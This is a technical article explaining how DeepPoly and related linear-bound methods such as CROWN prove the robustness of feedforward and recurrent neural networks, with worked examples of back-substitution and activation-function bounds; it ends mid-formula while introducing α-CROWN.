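# DeepPoly and the verification of LSTM and GRU networks with linear bounds

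## Proving that a network's answer cannot change

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that seeks mathematical proofs about how trained networks behave. Most of the work concerns robustness, the requirement that a small change to an input does not change the network's answer. Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). The method proves robustness by bounding every neuron's value between two linear functions. Other researchers later adapted it to recurrent networks, which process speech, text and sensor data one step at a time.

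Interest in such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies even though it classifies the originals correctly. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) describe a handwritten 0 that a digit classifier read as a 9 after an attack added a faint noise pattern. Slight vandalism on a stop sign can similarly mislead a car's vision system, as Albarghouthi (2021) notes in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*.

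### Local robustness

A classifier takes a vector x, for instance the brightness values of an image's pixels, and computes one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Let fⱼ(x) stand for the score of class j, and let t be the class that the network gives to x. The network is locally robust at x, for a radius ε, if

fₜ(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every class j ≠ t and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i.

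The inputs x′ within this distance form the perturbation region, a box with sides of length 2ε around x. To certify x is to prove that the network gives the same class on the whole perturbation region. A verifier, a program that attempts such proofs, usually works with the differences fₜ − fⱼ. The property holds if every difference has a lower bound above zero on the region. A network with ten classes requires nine lower bounds.

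The guarantee covers only a single input and its surroundings, and it does not establish that class t is the right class. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that a network that puts every input into the same class is perfectly robust but has very low accuracy. They also explain that researchers settle for local properties because a global property has to hold without reference to any particular test input. Such a property is hard even to write down for images or text because a single pixel, for example, has no clear meaning.

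Testing cannot prove that a network is robust, because there are too many images to try. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. If each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. Gehr and colleagues counted more than 10^1154 images in a more realistic case, in which an attacker may brighten 84 of the pixels in a picture of an 8 and the computer stores each brightness as a 64-bit number. An attack algorithm can search such a region, usually by following the gradient of the scores. Finding a single misclassified x′ disproves robustness, but failing to find one does not prove it, because the search does not check every image.

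### Soundness and completeness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the two qualities by which researchers classify verifiers. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. The two qualities are independent. For example, a program that runs an attack and reports "robust" whenever the attack fails is complete, since a robust network has no adversarial examples to find, but it is not sound.

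DeepPoly and related methods are sound, so any property they prove holds. They are also incomplete, so they can fail to prove a property that is true. When a proof fails, the region may contain an adversarial example, or the bounds may have been too loose to exclude one, and the result is therefore "unknown" rather than "unsafe". The annual competition for verifiers scores unknown and wrong answers differently. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

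Incomplete methods exist because complete ones can take too long to run. Even for plain feedforward networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, deciding robustness is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. In 2018, Gehr and colleagues compared their incomplete verifier, AI2, with Reluplex, a complete one, on 60 robustness properties of MNIST networks, allowing an hour for each property. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 in one of its more precise settings proved 57 properties and Reluplex proved 3. With nine such layers, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none, although Reluplex found counterexamples to some of the properties.

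Complete verifiers have improved a great deal since then, partly by incorporating incomplete methods. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds of the kind DeepPoly uses with branch and bound, a strategy that splits a problem into smaller cases and tries a fast, sound method on each. Tighter linear bounds mean fewer cases to split, so they help complete verifiers too.

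The proofs are sound for an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave well in theory but misbehave on particular hardware or software. None of the verifiers they tested detected this. Many verifiers, including DeepPoly, control the rounding errors in their own arithmetic, but this protects only the proof about the idealised network and does not extend it to the deployed one.

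### Computing with intervals

DeepPoly proves properties of infinitely many inputs at once by using abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977 for analyzing computer programs. Abstract interpretation replaces a set of values that is too large to list with a simple shape that contains it, and then computes with the shapes. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, compares this to rounding up a shopping bill. Prices of €9.95, €35.85, €24.95 and €4.85 become €10, €40, €25 and €5, which add up to €80, while the true total is €75.60. A shopper with €80 can therefore be sure of having enough, but one with €78 can't tell from the rounded total that €78 is also enough.

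A family of shapes is called an abstract domain. For each operation in the network, the domain needs an abstract transformer, a rule that turns a shape for the operation's inputs into a shape for its outputs. The transformer is sound if the output shape contains every value the operation can produce from points in the input shape. Applying sound transformers in sequence is also sound, so we can design one for each kind of operation and apply them layer by layer.

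The simplest domain uses intervals, recording two numbers for each neuron, l and u, called its concrete bounds. The neuron's value must lie between them. A neuron in an ordinary network first computes a weighted sum of earlier neurons plus a constant. The lower bound of the sum uses l for each neuron with a positive weight and u for each with a negative weight, and the upper bound does the reverse. The neuron then applies an activation function such as ReLU. Because ReLU never decreases, applying it to the two ends of the interval gives the new bounds.

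Interval arithmetic is fast but loses a lot of precision. For example, a network can compute y = x − x, with x in [−1, 1], using one neuron for −x and another that adds x to the result. The intervals for x and −x are both [−1, 1], so interval arithmetic bounds y by [−2, 2], even though y is always 0. It treats the two occurrences of x as independent, and so allows for the impossible case in which x is 1 in one place and −1 in the other.

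The same loss can make a proof fail in an ordinary-looking network. Urban gives an example with two inputs, here called a and b, which both range over [0, 1]. The hidden neurons stay at or above zero on this region, so their ReLUs change nothing and the table omits them.

| Neuron | Computed from the layer before | Interval arithmetic | Written in terms of the inputs | Resulting bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
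| p | a + b + 4 | [4, 6] | a + b + 4 | [4, 6] |
| q | 0.5a + 0.5b + 3 | [3, 4] | 0.5a + 0.5b + 3 | [3, 4] |
| r | 2p + 3q | [17, 24] | 3.5a + 3.5b + 17 | [17, 24] |
| s | p − q | [0, 3] | 0.5a + 0.5b + 1 | [1, 2] |
| first score | r − s − 14 | [0, 10] | 3a + 3b + 2 | [2, 8] |
| second score | 0.5r − 1.5s − 8 | [−4, 4] | a + b − 1 | [−1, 1] |

Interval arithmetic gives overlapping ranges for the two scores, so the proof fails. The intervals first become too wide at s. Both p and q grow with a + b, so much of their variation cancels in p − q, but intervals don't record this shared dependence. The linear expressions keep it. They give a lower bound of 2 for the first score and an upper bound of 1 for the second, which proves that the network's answer cannot change within the region.

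The linear expressions are exact here because no ReLU has an input that can take both signs. When one does, its output is no longer a linear function of the inputs, and a verifier has to approximate it to keep track of how neurons depend on each other.

### Zonotopes, polyhedra and linear programs

Zonotopes take more computation than intervals but keep some of the dependence between neurons. They represent each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables that range over [−1, 1], so x = e and −x = −e add up to exactly 0. General polyhedra, the shapes that finite sets of linear inequalities can describe, are even more precise but require much more computation, because the number of inequalities can grow exponentially during the analysis.

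Gehr and colleagues illustrate the scale with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The box around these points contains 9 points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope 7 and the polyhedron 5. The proof must cover every extra point, even though the network never takes that value.

Their experiments measured the effect of this precision on real networks. On the MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, intervals proved 11 of the 60 properties and zonotopes proved 43. On a network of the same size for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, intervals proved 25 and zonotopes 35. The 60 properties come from only ten images at six levels of brightening, so the exact proportions mean little, though zonotopes proved more on both networks. Polyhedra took several days to finish on the smallest networks in the study, and the researchers left them out of the comparison.

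A better transformer can also make a domain more useful without changing its shapes. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented DeepZ, a zonotope verifier with approximations designed for neural networks. It reached 97% verification accuracy at ε = 0.1 on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, taking 133 seconds on average.

Polyhedra take more computation than intervals or zonotopes partly because finding a bound requires solving a linear program (LP). An interval already includes its bounds, and a zonotope's bound can be found by setting each shared variable to 1 or −1 according to the sign of its weight. An LP is the problem of minimising or maximising a linear function of several variables subject to a set of linear inequalities. Algorithms exist that solve LPs in time polynomial in the number of variables and inequalities.

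One linear program is therefore manageable, but a verifier that uses linear programs to find both concrete bounds of every neuron has to solve two per neuron, and the programs get larger with each layer. If the only inequalities are the limits on each input, the solution is immediate, because the sign of an input's coefficient determines which end of that input's interval to use. The last column of the table above can be computed entirely this way.

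### Recurrent networks

The networks described so far are feedforward, meaning that data pass once through a fixed series of layers. A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or short slices of a sound recording. It applies one cell, with the same weights, at every time step. The cell computes a new state from the current element of the sequence and the state from the previous step. The network can then compute its class scores from the final state.

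Loops are hard to analyze in ordinary programs, but a recurrent network repeats its cell a number of times fixed by the length of the input, as Albarghouthi observes. A verifier can therefore write out one copy of the cell for each time step and treat the result as a deep feedforward network. In principle, the methods for feedforward networks then apply.

In practice, the bounds get looser over time because approximation errors at one step pass through the recurrent connections into the next and accumulate (Lin and Hong, 2026, *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*). The two most common kinds of cell, the LSTM and the GRU, are also difficult to bound because their gates multiply two quantities that both vary with the input, and such a product is not linear even where both factors are.

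Interval analysis is fast enough for networks of any realistic size, but it discards the relationships between neuron values that many proofs depend on. General polyhedra preserve far more of these relationships but require too much computation even for small networks. How much linear structure can a verifier keep while still running in a practical amount of time, first in feedforward networks and then through the gates of recurrent ones?

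## The DeepPoly domain and back-substitution

DeepPoly keeps two linear inequalities for each neuron, one bounding it from below and one from above, together with the concrete bounds l and u. A network with n neurons therefore needs only 2n inequalities. The inequalities can involve earlier neurons, so they preserve some of the dependence between neurons that intervals discard.

Before the analysis starts, the verifier rewrites the network as a sequence of assignments. Each hidden neuron becomes two variables, one for its pre-activation (the weighted sum) and one for the output of its activation function. Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and two outputs, which gives twelve variables, x1 to x12, numbered in the order the network computes them. DeepPoly treats each variable as a separate neuron with its own bounds.

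### The abstract element

An abstract element is the domain's description of a set of possible neuron values. For each neuron xᵢ it contains

- a lower symbolic bound lowᵢ and an upper symbolic bound upᵢ, both of the form v + w₁x₁ + … + wᵢ₋₁xᵢ₋₁, and
- two numbers lᵢ and uᵢ, the concrete bounds.

A neuron's symbolic bounds can involve only neurons with a smaller index, which rules out circular definitions. An input's two symbolic bounds are the constant endpoints of its interval.

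The element stands for the set

γ = { (x₁, …, xₙ) : lowᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ ≤ upᵢ(x) for every i }.

Each point in this set assigns a value to every neuron, including the inputs. The set contains every combination of values that the network can produce from the perturbation region, and usually some that it cannot.

The domain invariant requires every point in γ to satisfy the concrete bounds lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i. This is a separate condition because the definition of γ does not include the concrete bounds.

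The invariant sometimes forces DeepPoly to record a looser concrete bound than seems necessary. Suppose the pre-activation of a ReLU ranges over [−1, 2] and DeepPoly uses the pre-activation itself as the lower symbolic bound on the output. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, but this symbolic bound allows values down to −1. DeepPoly therefore has to record −1 as the concrete lower bound, because 0 would exclude points that belong to γ.

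DeepPoly needs the invariant because it uses l and u whenever it bounds an activation function. The bounding lines are valid only between l and u, so a point of γ outside that range would invalidate the proof. Storing l and u also saves time, because bounding a ReLU then takes a constant number of operations.

### One lower and one upper bound per neuron

The restriction to one symbolic bound on each side matters for unstable ReLUs, whose pre-activation can be negative or positive. Over an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the tightest linear description of y = max(0, x) is a triangle, bounded above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and below by the lines y = 0 and y = x. DeepPoly keeps the upper bound and whichever lower bound gives the region with the smaller area.

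Keeping both lower bounds would be more precise, but the number of inequalities would grow too quickly. In the example network, x7 is the sum of two ReLU outputs, x5 = max(0, x3) and x6 = max(0, x4). With two lower bounds for each of them, x7 would have four: 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. In general, a weighted sum of unstable ReLUs with p positive and q negative coefficients would have 2^p lower bounds and 2^q upper bounds. Thirty positive coefficients would give more than a billion lower bounds, and layers often have hundreds of neurons.

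Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the triangle relaxation can make the number of constraints on a single activation grow exponentially with network depth. A linear programming solver can use both lower sides of the triangle without writing out the combinations. DeepPoly gives up some of the triangle's precision so that it can compute its bounds by substitution alone.

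### Affine assignments and back-substitution

An affine assignment sets a neuron to a weighted sum of earlier neurons plus a constant:

xᵢ ← v + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ.

DeepPoly uses the right-hand side as both the lower and the upper symbolic bound. This loses no precision, since the two inequalities together are equivalent to the assignment. DeepPoly must then find the concrete bounds lᵢ and uᵢ.

To compute concrete bounds for a neuron, DeepPoly uses back-substitution. It replaces each neuron on the right-hand side of the symbolic bounds with that neuron's own symbolic bounds, and repeats this until only inputs remain. Inserting the neurons' concrete bounds at the first step is quicker, and is ordinary interval arithmetic.

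The sign of each coefficient determines which symbolic bound to insert. Suppose that v + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ is a lower bound on xᵢ. A sum is smallest when the terms with positive coefficients are small and the quantities with negative coefficients are large. DeepPoly therefore replaces xⱼ by lowⱼ where wⱼ is positive and by upⱼ where wⱼ is negative:

v + Σⱼ ( max(0, wⱼ) · lowⱼ(x) + min(0, wⱼ) · upⱼ(x) ).

For an upper bound, DeepPoly substitutes upⱼ where the coefficient is positive and lowⱼ where it is negative. After each substitution, it collects the terms for each neuron. Much of the gain in precision comes from this step, because terms with opposite signs can cancel.

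Once the expression contains only inputs, finding its minimum or maximum is simple. If each input can differ from its original value x⁰ᵢ by at most ε, the minimum of c + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ is

c + Σᵢ wᵢx⁰ᵢ − ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|,

and the maximum has a plus sign before ε. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the general version of this formula, which also covers regions that limit the Euclidean length of the change. Only the way of measuring the size of the coefficients differs.

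DeepPoly therefore analyzes the layers in order from input to output, but computes each bound by substituting backward toward the input. It must compute concrete bounds on a layer's pre-activations before it can construct the linear bounds on their activation functions, which it needs for every later back-substitution.

### A network with twelve neurons

In Singh and colleagues' example, both inputs range over [−1, 1]. The table lists what DeepPoly computes for each neuron, with the results of plain interval arithmetic in the last column. The last row shows x13, a variable that DeepPoly adds at the end for the difference between the two outputs.

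| Neuron | Assignment | Lower symbolic bound | Upper symbolic bound | DeepPoly's concrete bounds | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | input | −1 | 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| x2 | input | −1 | 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| x3 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | max(0, x3) | 0 | 0.5x3 + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x6 | max(0, x4) | 0 | 0.5x4 + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
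| x7 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | [0, 3] | [0, 4] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | x5 − x6 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | max(0, x7) | x7 | x7 | [0, 3] | [0, 4] |
| x10 | max(0, x8) | 0 | 0.5x8 + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | x9 + x10 + 1 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 5.5] | [1, 7] |
| x12 | x10 | x10 | x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x13 | x11 − x12 | x11 − x12 | x11 − x12 | [1, 4] | [−1, 7] |

The two methods agree up to x6. They first differ at x7, the sum of x5 and x6. Both of these neurons can reach 2, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. DeepPoly substitutes the upper symbolic bounds of x5 and x6, since both have positive coefficients, and then replaces x3 and x4:

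x7 = x5 + x6
≤ (0.5x3 + 1) + (0.5x4 + 1)
= 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2
= x1 + 2
≤ 3.

The input x2 cancels because it raises x3 and lowers x4 by the same amount, so x5 and x6 cannot both be at their maximum. The true maximum of x7 is 2, reached for instance when both inputs are 1. DeepPoly's bound of 3 is still not exact because the upper lines for x5 and x6 lie above the ReLU function at most points.

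For x8 = x5 − x6, the signs differ. The upper bound uses the upper symbolic bound of x5 and the lower one of x6:

x8 ≤ (0.5x3 + 1) − 0 = 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 2.

The lower bound uses the opposite pair:

x8 ≥ 0 − (0.5x4 + 1) = −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 1 ≥ −2.

Interval arithmetic gives the same two numbers, so back-substitution gains nothing at x8.

The pre-activation x7 can't be negative, so x9 equals x7 and needs no approximation. The pre-activation x8 can be positive or negative, so x10 gets the same kind of bounds as x5 and x6.

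The upper bound on the first output, x11, takes the longest calculation. DeepPoly replaces x9 by x7 and x10 by 0.5x8 + 1, and continues down to the inputs:

x11 = x9 + x10 + 1
≤ x7 + 0.5x8 + 2
= 1.5x5 + 0.5x6 + 2
≤ 1.5(0.5x3 + 1) + 0.5(0.5x4 + 1) + 2
= 0.75x3 + 0.25x4 + 4
= x1 + 0.5x2 + 4
≤ 5.5.

In the third line, DeepPoly collects the x5 and x6 terms from x7 and x8. The coefficient of x6 falls to 0.5 because x6 has a positive sign in x7 and a negative one in x8. The true maximum of x11 is 5, while interval arithmetic gives 7. Replacing x10, x5 and x6 by their lower symbolic bounds of 0 gives x11 a lower bound of 1. For the second output, x12, the same procedure gives [0, 2].

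### Proving the property

The network puts an input into the first class if x11 is greater than x12. DeepPoly has shown that x11 lies in [1, 5.5] and x12 in [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals gives only x11 − x12 ≥ 1 − 2 = −1, which does not prove that x11 is greater than x12.

The subtraction fails because both outputs contain x10. The lower bound on x11 assumes that x10 is 0, while the upper bound on x12 assumes that it is 2. DeepPoly avoids this contradiction by adding the assignment x13 ← x11 − x12 and back-substituting the new neuron:

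x13 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10
= x9 + 1
= x7 + 1
= x5 + x6 + 1
≥ 1.

The term x10 disappears before DeepPoly replaces it with a bound, so the approximation at that neuron has no effect. The difference is always at least 1, so the network gives the first class on the whole perturbation region. The upper bound on x13 is 4, although the proof doesn't use it. The true range of the difference is [1, 3].

With more than two classes, DeepPoly adds one such assignment for each competing class. Since the additional neurons are weighted sums, adding them loses no precision. DeepPoly handles other properties that are linear in the outputs the same way.

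### Why the bounds are sound

Singh and colleagues prove by induction that back-substitution gives a valid bound. Let b₁, b₂, … be the successive expressions in the calculation of a lower bound on xᵢ. The first, b₁, is the lower symbolic bound on xᵢ, so by definition b₁(x) ≤ xᵢ for every point in γ.

Suppose that bₛ(x) ≤ xᵢ, and take any term wⱼxⱼ of bₛ. If wⱼ is positive, multiplying lowⱼ(x) ≤ xⱼ by wⱼ gives wⱼ · lowⱼ(x) ≤ wⱼxⱼ. If wⱼ is negative, multiplying xⱼ ≤ upⱼ(x) by wⱼ reverses the inequality and gives wⱼ · upⱼ(x) ≤ wⱼxⱼ. In both cases the replacement is no larger than the original term, so adding up the terms gives bₛ₊₁(x) ≤ bₛ(x) ≤ xᵢ.

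The calculation ends because every symbolic bound involves only neurons with smaller indices, so each substitution lowers the highest index in the expression until only a constant remains. This constant is lᵢ, and the induction shows that it is a lower bound on xᵢ throughout γ. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that uᵢ is an upper bound. Affine assignments therefore preserve the domain invariant.

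A separate proof for each activation function shows that the function lies between its two lines on [l, u]. Together, these proofs guarantee that γ contains all the values the network can take on the perturbation region. The induction also shows that DeepPoly can lose precision, with bₛ₊₁ falling below bₛ, only where the calculation passes through an activation function that DeepPoly had to approximate. Replacing the result of an affine assignment changes nothing, because its two symbolic bounds are equal.

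*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ConstraintFlow, a language in which researchers can specify a verifier and have its soundness proved automatically. For DeepPoly, soundness requires each neuron's value to satisfy four inequalities, one for each of its two concrete and two symbolic bounds.

The induction assumes exact arithmetic. To account for floating-point rounding errors, DeepPoly stores each coefficient as a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. Occasionally an interval contains both negative and positive numbers. The coefficient's sign, which determines which symbolic bound to use, is then unclear, so DeepPoly substitutes the neuron's concrete bounds instead.

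### Cost and early stopping

Let L be the number of layers and n_max the largest number of neurons in one layer. Carrying an expression back through one layer of weights means multiplying a row of up to n_max coefficients by a matrix with up to n_max² entries. The expression passes through at most L layers, so computing the concrete bounds of one neuron takes O(n_max²·L) operations. This is the same order of growth as running the network on one input.

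DeepPoly repeats the calculation for each of up to n_max·L neurons, so the total work is O(n_max³·L²). Doubling the number of layers multiplies the work by about four, and doubling their width multiplies it by about eight. The bounds of neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so a verifier can compute them in parallel.

Back-substitution can also stop early. The concrete bounds of every layer are valid, so the verifier can insert them at any point and still obtain a sound result. Singh and colleagues suggest trading precision for speed by substituting all the way back for only some of the neurons, or by stopping at a chosen layer. Stopping early can give a looser bound, as it does for x7. When the substitution reaches x3 and x4, the expression is 0.5x3 + 0.5x4 + 2, and inserting their upper bounds of 2 gives 4, which is no better than interval arithmetic. The bound falls to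 3 only after the last substitution, when x2 cancels.

Stopping back-substitution early sometimes makes no difference to the result. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. GPUPoly stops refining the bounds on a ReLU's pre-activation once they exclude a change of sign, because the relaxation of that ReLU is then exact and tighter bounds would not improve it. In the example, the first interval for x7 is [0, 4], so x9 = x7. GPUPoly could stop there without affecting the later proof that x13 ≥ 1.

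*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) limits back-substitution more strictly. Its verifier, BBPoly, restricts how far an expression is substituted back and summarises blocks of layers so that later calculations can cross a whole block in one step. BBPoly was about as precise as DeepPoly and used less time and memory. It also analysed networks with up to a million neurons, on which DeepPoly did not finish within a reasonable time limit.

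### The relation to CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) also arrived at this kind of bound, but from machine learning rather than program analysis. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* presented CROWN two months before DeepPoly appeared. CROWN computes a lower bound on the smallest change an attacker must make to an input to change the network's answer. It uses binary search to look for the largest change size, ε, at which the proof still succeeds.

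CROWN derives its bounds without abstract elements or transformers. Its central theorem is that if each activation function lies between two lines, then each output lies between two linear functions of the input, whose coefficients have explicit formulas. CROWN computes these coefficients backward through the layers, and the sign of each accumulated coefficient determines whether it uses the upper or the lower line, exactly as in back-substitution. Zhang and colleagues also recommend bounding the difference between two scores directly, by subtracting the corresponding rows of the last weight matrix. They give the total time complexity for m layers of n neurons as O(m²n³), the same as DeepPoly's.

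CROWN extends an earlier method, Fast-Lin, which required the two lines around a ReLU to be parallel. Allowing different slopes raised the certified ε by 19 to 26 percent on two large networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. DeepPoly's ReLU bounds can also have different slopes, while those of zonotopes cannot.

Baader and colleagues later called DeepPoly "mathematically identical to CROWN", and LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, also describe the two analyses as equivalent. Both methods propagate bounds in the same way, but the original papers use different lines to bound sigmoid and tanh. For ReLU, they choose the same lower line except when the interval is symmetric around zero, where DeepPoly uses 0 and CROWN uses the pre-activation.

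This exception matters in the twelve-neuron example because x3 and x4 both range over [−2, 2]. With CROWN's choice, the lower bounds on x5 and x6 are x3 and x4. The bound on the difference between the outputs is then only x13 ≥ x3 + x4 + 1 = 2x1 + 1 ≥ −1, so the proof fails. Such exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but the example shows that the choice of one line can decide whether a proof succeeds.

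### Tools that use this propagation

ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which developed DeepPoly, maintains an implementation called ERAN and distributes it with GPUPoly and several analyses that are more precise but slower. ERAN accounts for rounding errors except in the parts that call a linear programming solver.

The most widely used implementation today is auto_LiRPA, a Python library from the CROWN side that runs on graphics processors and supports many kinds of network, including recurrent ones. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, both build on it. These tools use a variant called α-CROWN, which improves the slopes of the lower ReLU lines by gradient steps. Each step repeats the whole backward calculation with new slopes.

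Luna makes the same analyses available in C++, so that verifiers written in other languages don't have to call Python. It first runs interval arithmetic through the whole network. It then tightens the pre-activation bounds by back-substitution, but only for neurons that could still take either sign, and finally runs one backward pass from the output. Luna encodes the property to be proved as an extra layer at the end, like x13 in the example. Users can skip the second step to save time, but the bounds are then looser. Like most leading tools, Luna does not correct for rounding in its own arithmetic, so its guarantees are less strict than ERAN's.

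The competition results reported by Ladner and colleagues give an indication of how many properties bound propagation can prove without a search. One entrant, SuperSimple, first runs an attack to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and finally α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if none of these settles the question. In the main part of the competition, it proved 544 properties on a machine without a graphics processor, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines adjustable ReLU slopes with zonotopes and a branch-and-bound search. PyRAT, in third place, uses zonotopes rather than CROWN's bounds.

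Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the propagation itself in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. They consider attacks in which the change to the input has a limited Euclidean length. For the inputs within this limit, a separate interval for each neuron allows many combinations of values that the network cannot produce. Their method describes the possible pre-activations more closely and fits the lines around the activation functions to that description. It still carries the resulting linear bounds back to the input layer by layer.

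## Linear bounds for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh

DeepPoly handles weighted sums exactly, so it loses precision only at activation functions. For each activation function, it needs one line below the function and one above it over the interval [l, u] of possible pre-activations. Any such pair of lines gives a sound proof, but some pairs give much tighter bounds than others.

### ReLU

DeepPoly's symbolic bounds for a ReLU are exact when the interval [l, u] of its pre-activation x does not cross 0. If u ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs 0, so both bounds are 0. If l ≥ 0, it outputs x, so both bounds are x.

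An unstable ReLU has l < 0 < u. Its graph bends upward at the origin, so it never rises above the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u):

max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Any other valid upper line must be at least 0 at x = l and at least u at x = u, so it lies on or above the chord throughout [l, u]. The chord is therefore the best upper line regardless of the rest of the network.

The lower line does involve a choice. For any λ between 0 and 1, the line λx stays below the ReLU: when x is negative, λx is at most 0, and when x is positive, λx is at most x. The area between this line and the chord is

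½(u − l)(u − λ(u + l)).

This area is linear in λ, so it is smallest at λ = 0, where it is ½u(u − l), or at λ = 1, where it is ½(−l)(u − l). DeepPoly uses λ = 0 if u ≤ −l and λ = 1 otherwise. On [−1, 2], the areas are 3 and 1.5, so it uses λ = 1. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab made this rule the default in ERAN, but users can turn it off.

The new concrete bounds are λl and u. When λ = 1, the lower bound is l rather than 0 because the domain invariant requires the concrete bounds to include every value that the symbolic bounds allow.

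### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. Both are convex (curving upward) for negative x and concave (curving downward) for positive x, so their slope is greatest at 0 and decreases on either side. DeepPoly's rule relies only on these properties, so it is the same for both functions, written g here.

Since g always increases, the concrete bounds on its output are g(l) and g(u). The rule uses two slopes, that of the chord and the smaller of the slopes at the two ends:

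λ = (g(u) − g(l))/(u − l) and λ′ = min(g′(l), g′(u)).

- The lower line is g(l) + λ(x − l) if l > 0, and g(l) + λ′(x − l) otherwise.
- The upper line is g(u) + λ(x − u) if u ≤ 0, and g(u) + λ′(x − u) otherwise.

If l = u, both lines are the constant g(l).

Singh and colleagues prove the lower line valid in two cases. If l > 0, then g is concave on the interval, and a concave function never falls below its chord. Otherwise, the slope of g is smallest at one of the two endpoints, because it rises until 0 and falls afterwards. It is therefore at least λ′ everywhere on the interval, and

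g(x) = g(l) + ∫ₗˣ g′(t) dt ≥ g(l) + λ′(x − l).

The proof for the upper line is the same, working backward from u.

The sigmoid rises from 0.269 to 0.881 on [−1, 2], and its slopes at the two ends are 0.197 and 0.105. Because the interval contains 0, both lines have slope 0.105. The table compares them with two tangents to the curve.

| x | DeepPoly's lower line | Tangent at −1 | σ(x) | Tangent at 1 | DeepPoly's upper line |
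|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.338 | 0.566 |
| 0 | 0.374 | 0.466 | 0.500 | 0.534 | 0.671 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 0.662 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.776 |
| 2 | 0.584 | 0.859 | 0.881 | 0.928 | 0.881 |

DeepPoly's lower line is lower than it needs to be, because the tangent at −1 starts from the same point, is higher everywhere else on the interval and still stays below the sigmoid. Of the two upper lines, the tangent at 1 is tighter up to about x = 1.49, and DeepPoly's line is tighter after that.

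CROWN uses such tangents and runs a binary search to find where they touch the curve. DeepPoly's rule needs no search, but on intervals that contain 0 its two lines are always parallel and can be far apart.

### Why the smallest area can be the wrong choice

Area is a local criterion that gives equal weight to every pre-activation in the interval and counts the space on both sides of the function. But a bound on the final margin (the difference between two class scores) depends on the worst input, and back-substitution computes it using only one of each neuron's two lines, chosen by the sign of the neuron's coefficient.

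A single ReLU is enough to show the problem. Let y = max(0, x) with x in [−1, 2], and suppose the margin is

m = y − 0.5x + 0.25.

The true minimum of m is 0.25, at x = 0, so the property holds. Replacing y with λx gives m ≥ (λ − 0.5)x + 0.25. DeepPoly's choice, λ = 1, gives a lower bound of −0.25, and λ = 0 gives −0.75, so the proof fails either way. With λ = 0.5, x cancels and the bound is exactly 0.25. The area rule would not choose λ = 0.5, because its area is 2.25, compared with 1.5 for λ = 1.

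The best slope also depends on the property being verified. If the margin were y + 0.25, only λ = 0 would give the exact bound. A rule that chooses λ from l and u alone therefore cannot give the exact bound in both cases.

### Tuning the lines for the final margin

Xu and colleagues introduced α-CROWN in 2021 to choose these slopes by optimisation. Their method treats the lower slope of each unstable ReLU as an adjustable parameter, α. Let L(x, α) be the linear lower bound on the margin that back-substitution produces with these slopes. α-CROWN looks for

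max over α of ( min over x in the perturbation region of L(x, α) ).

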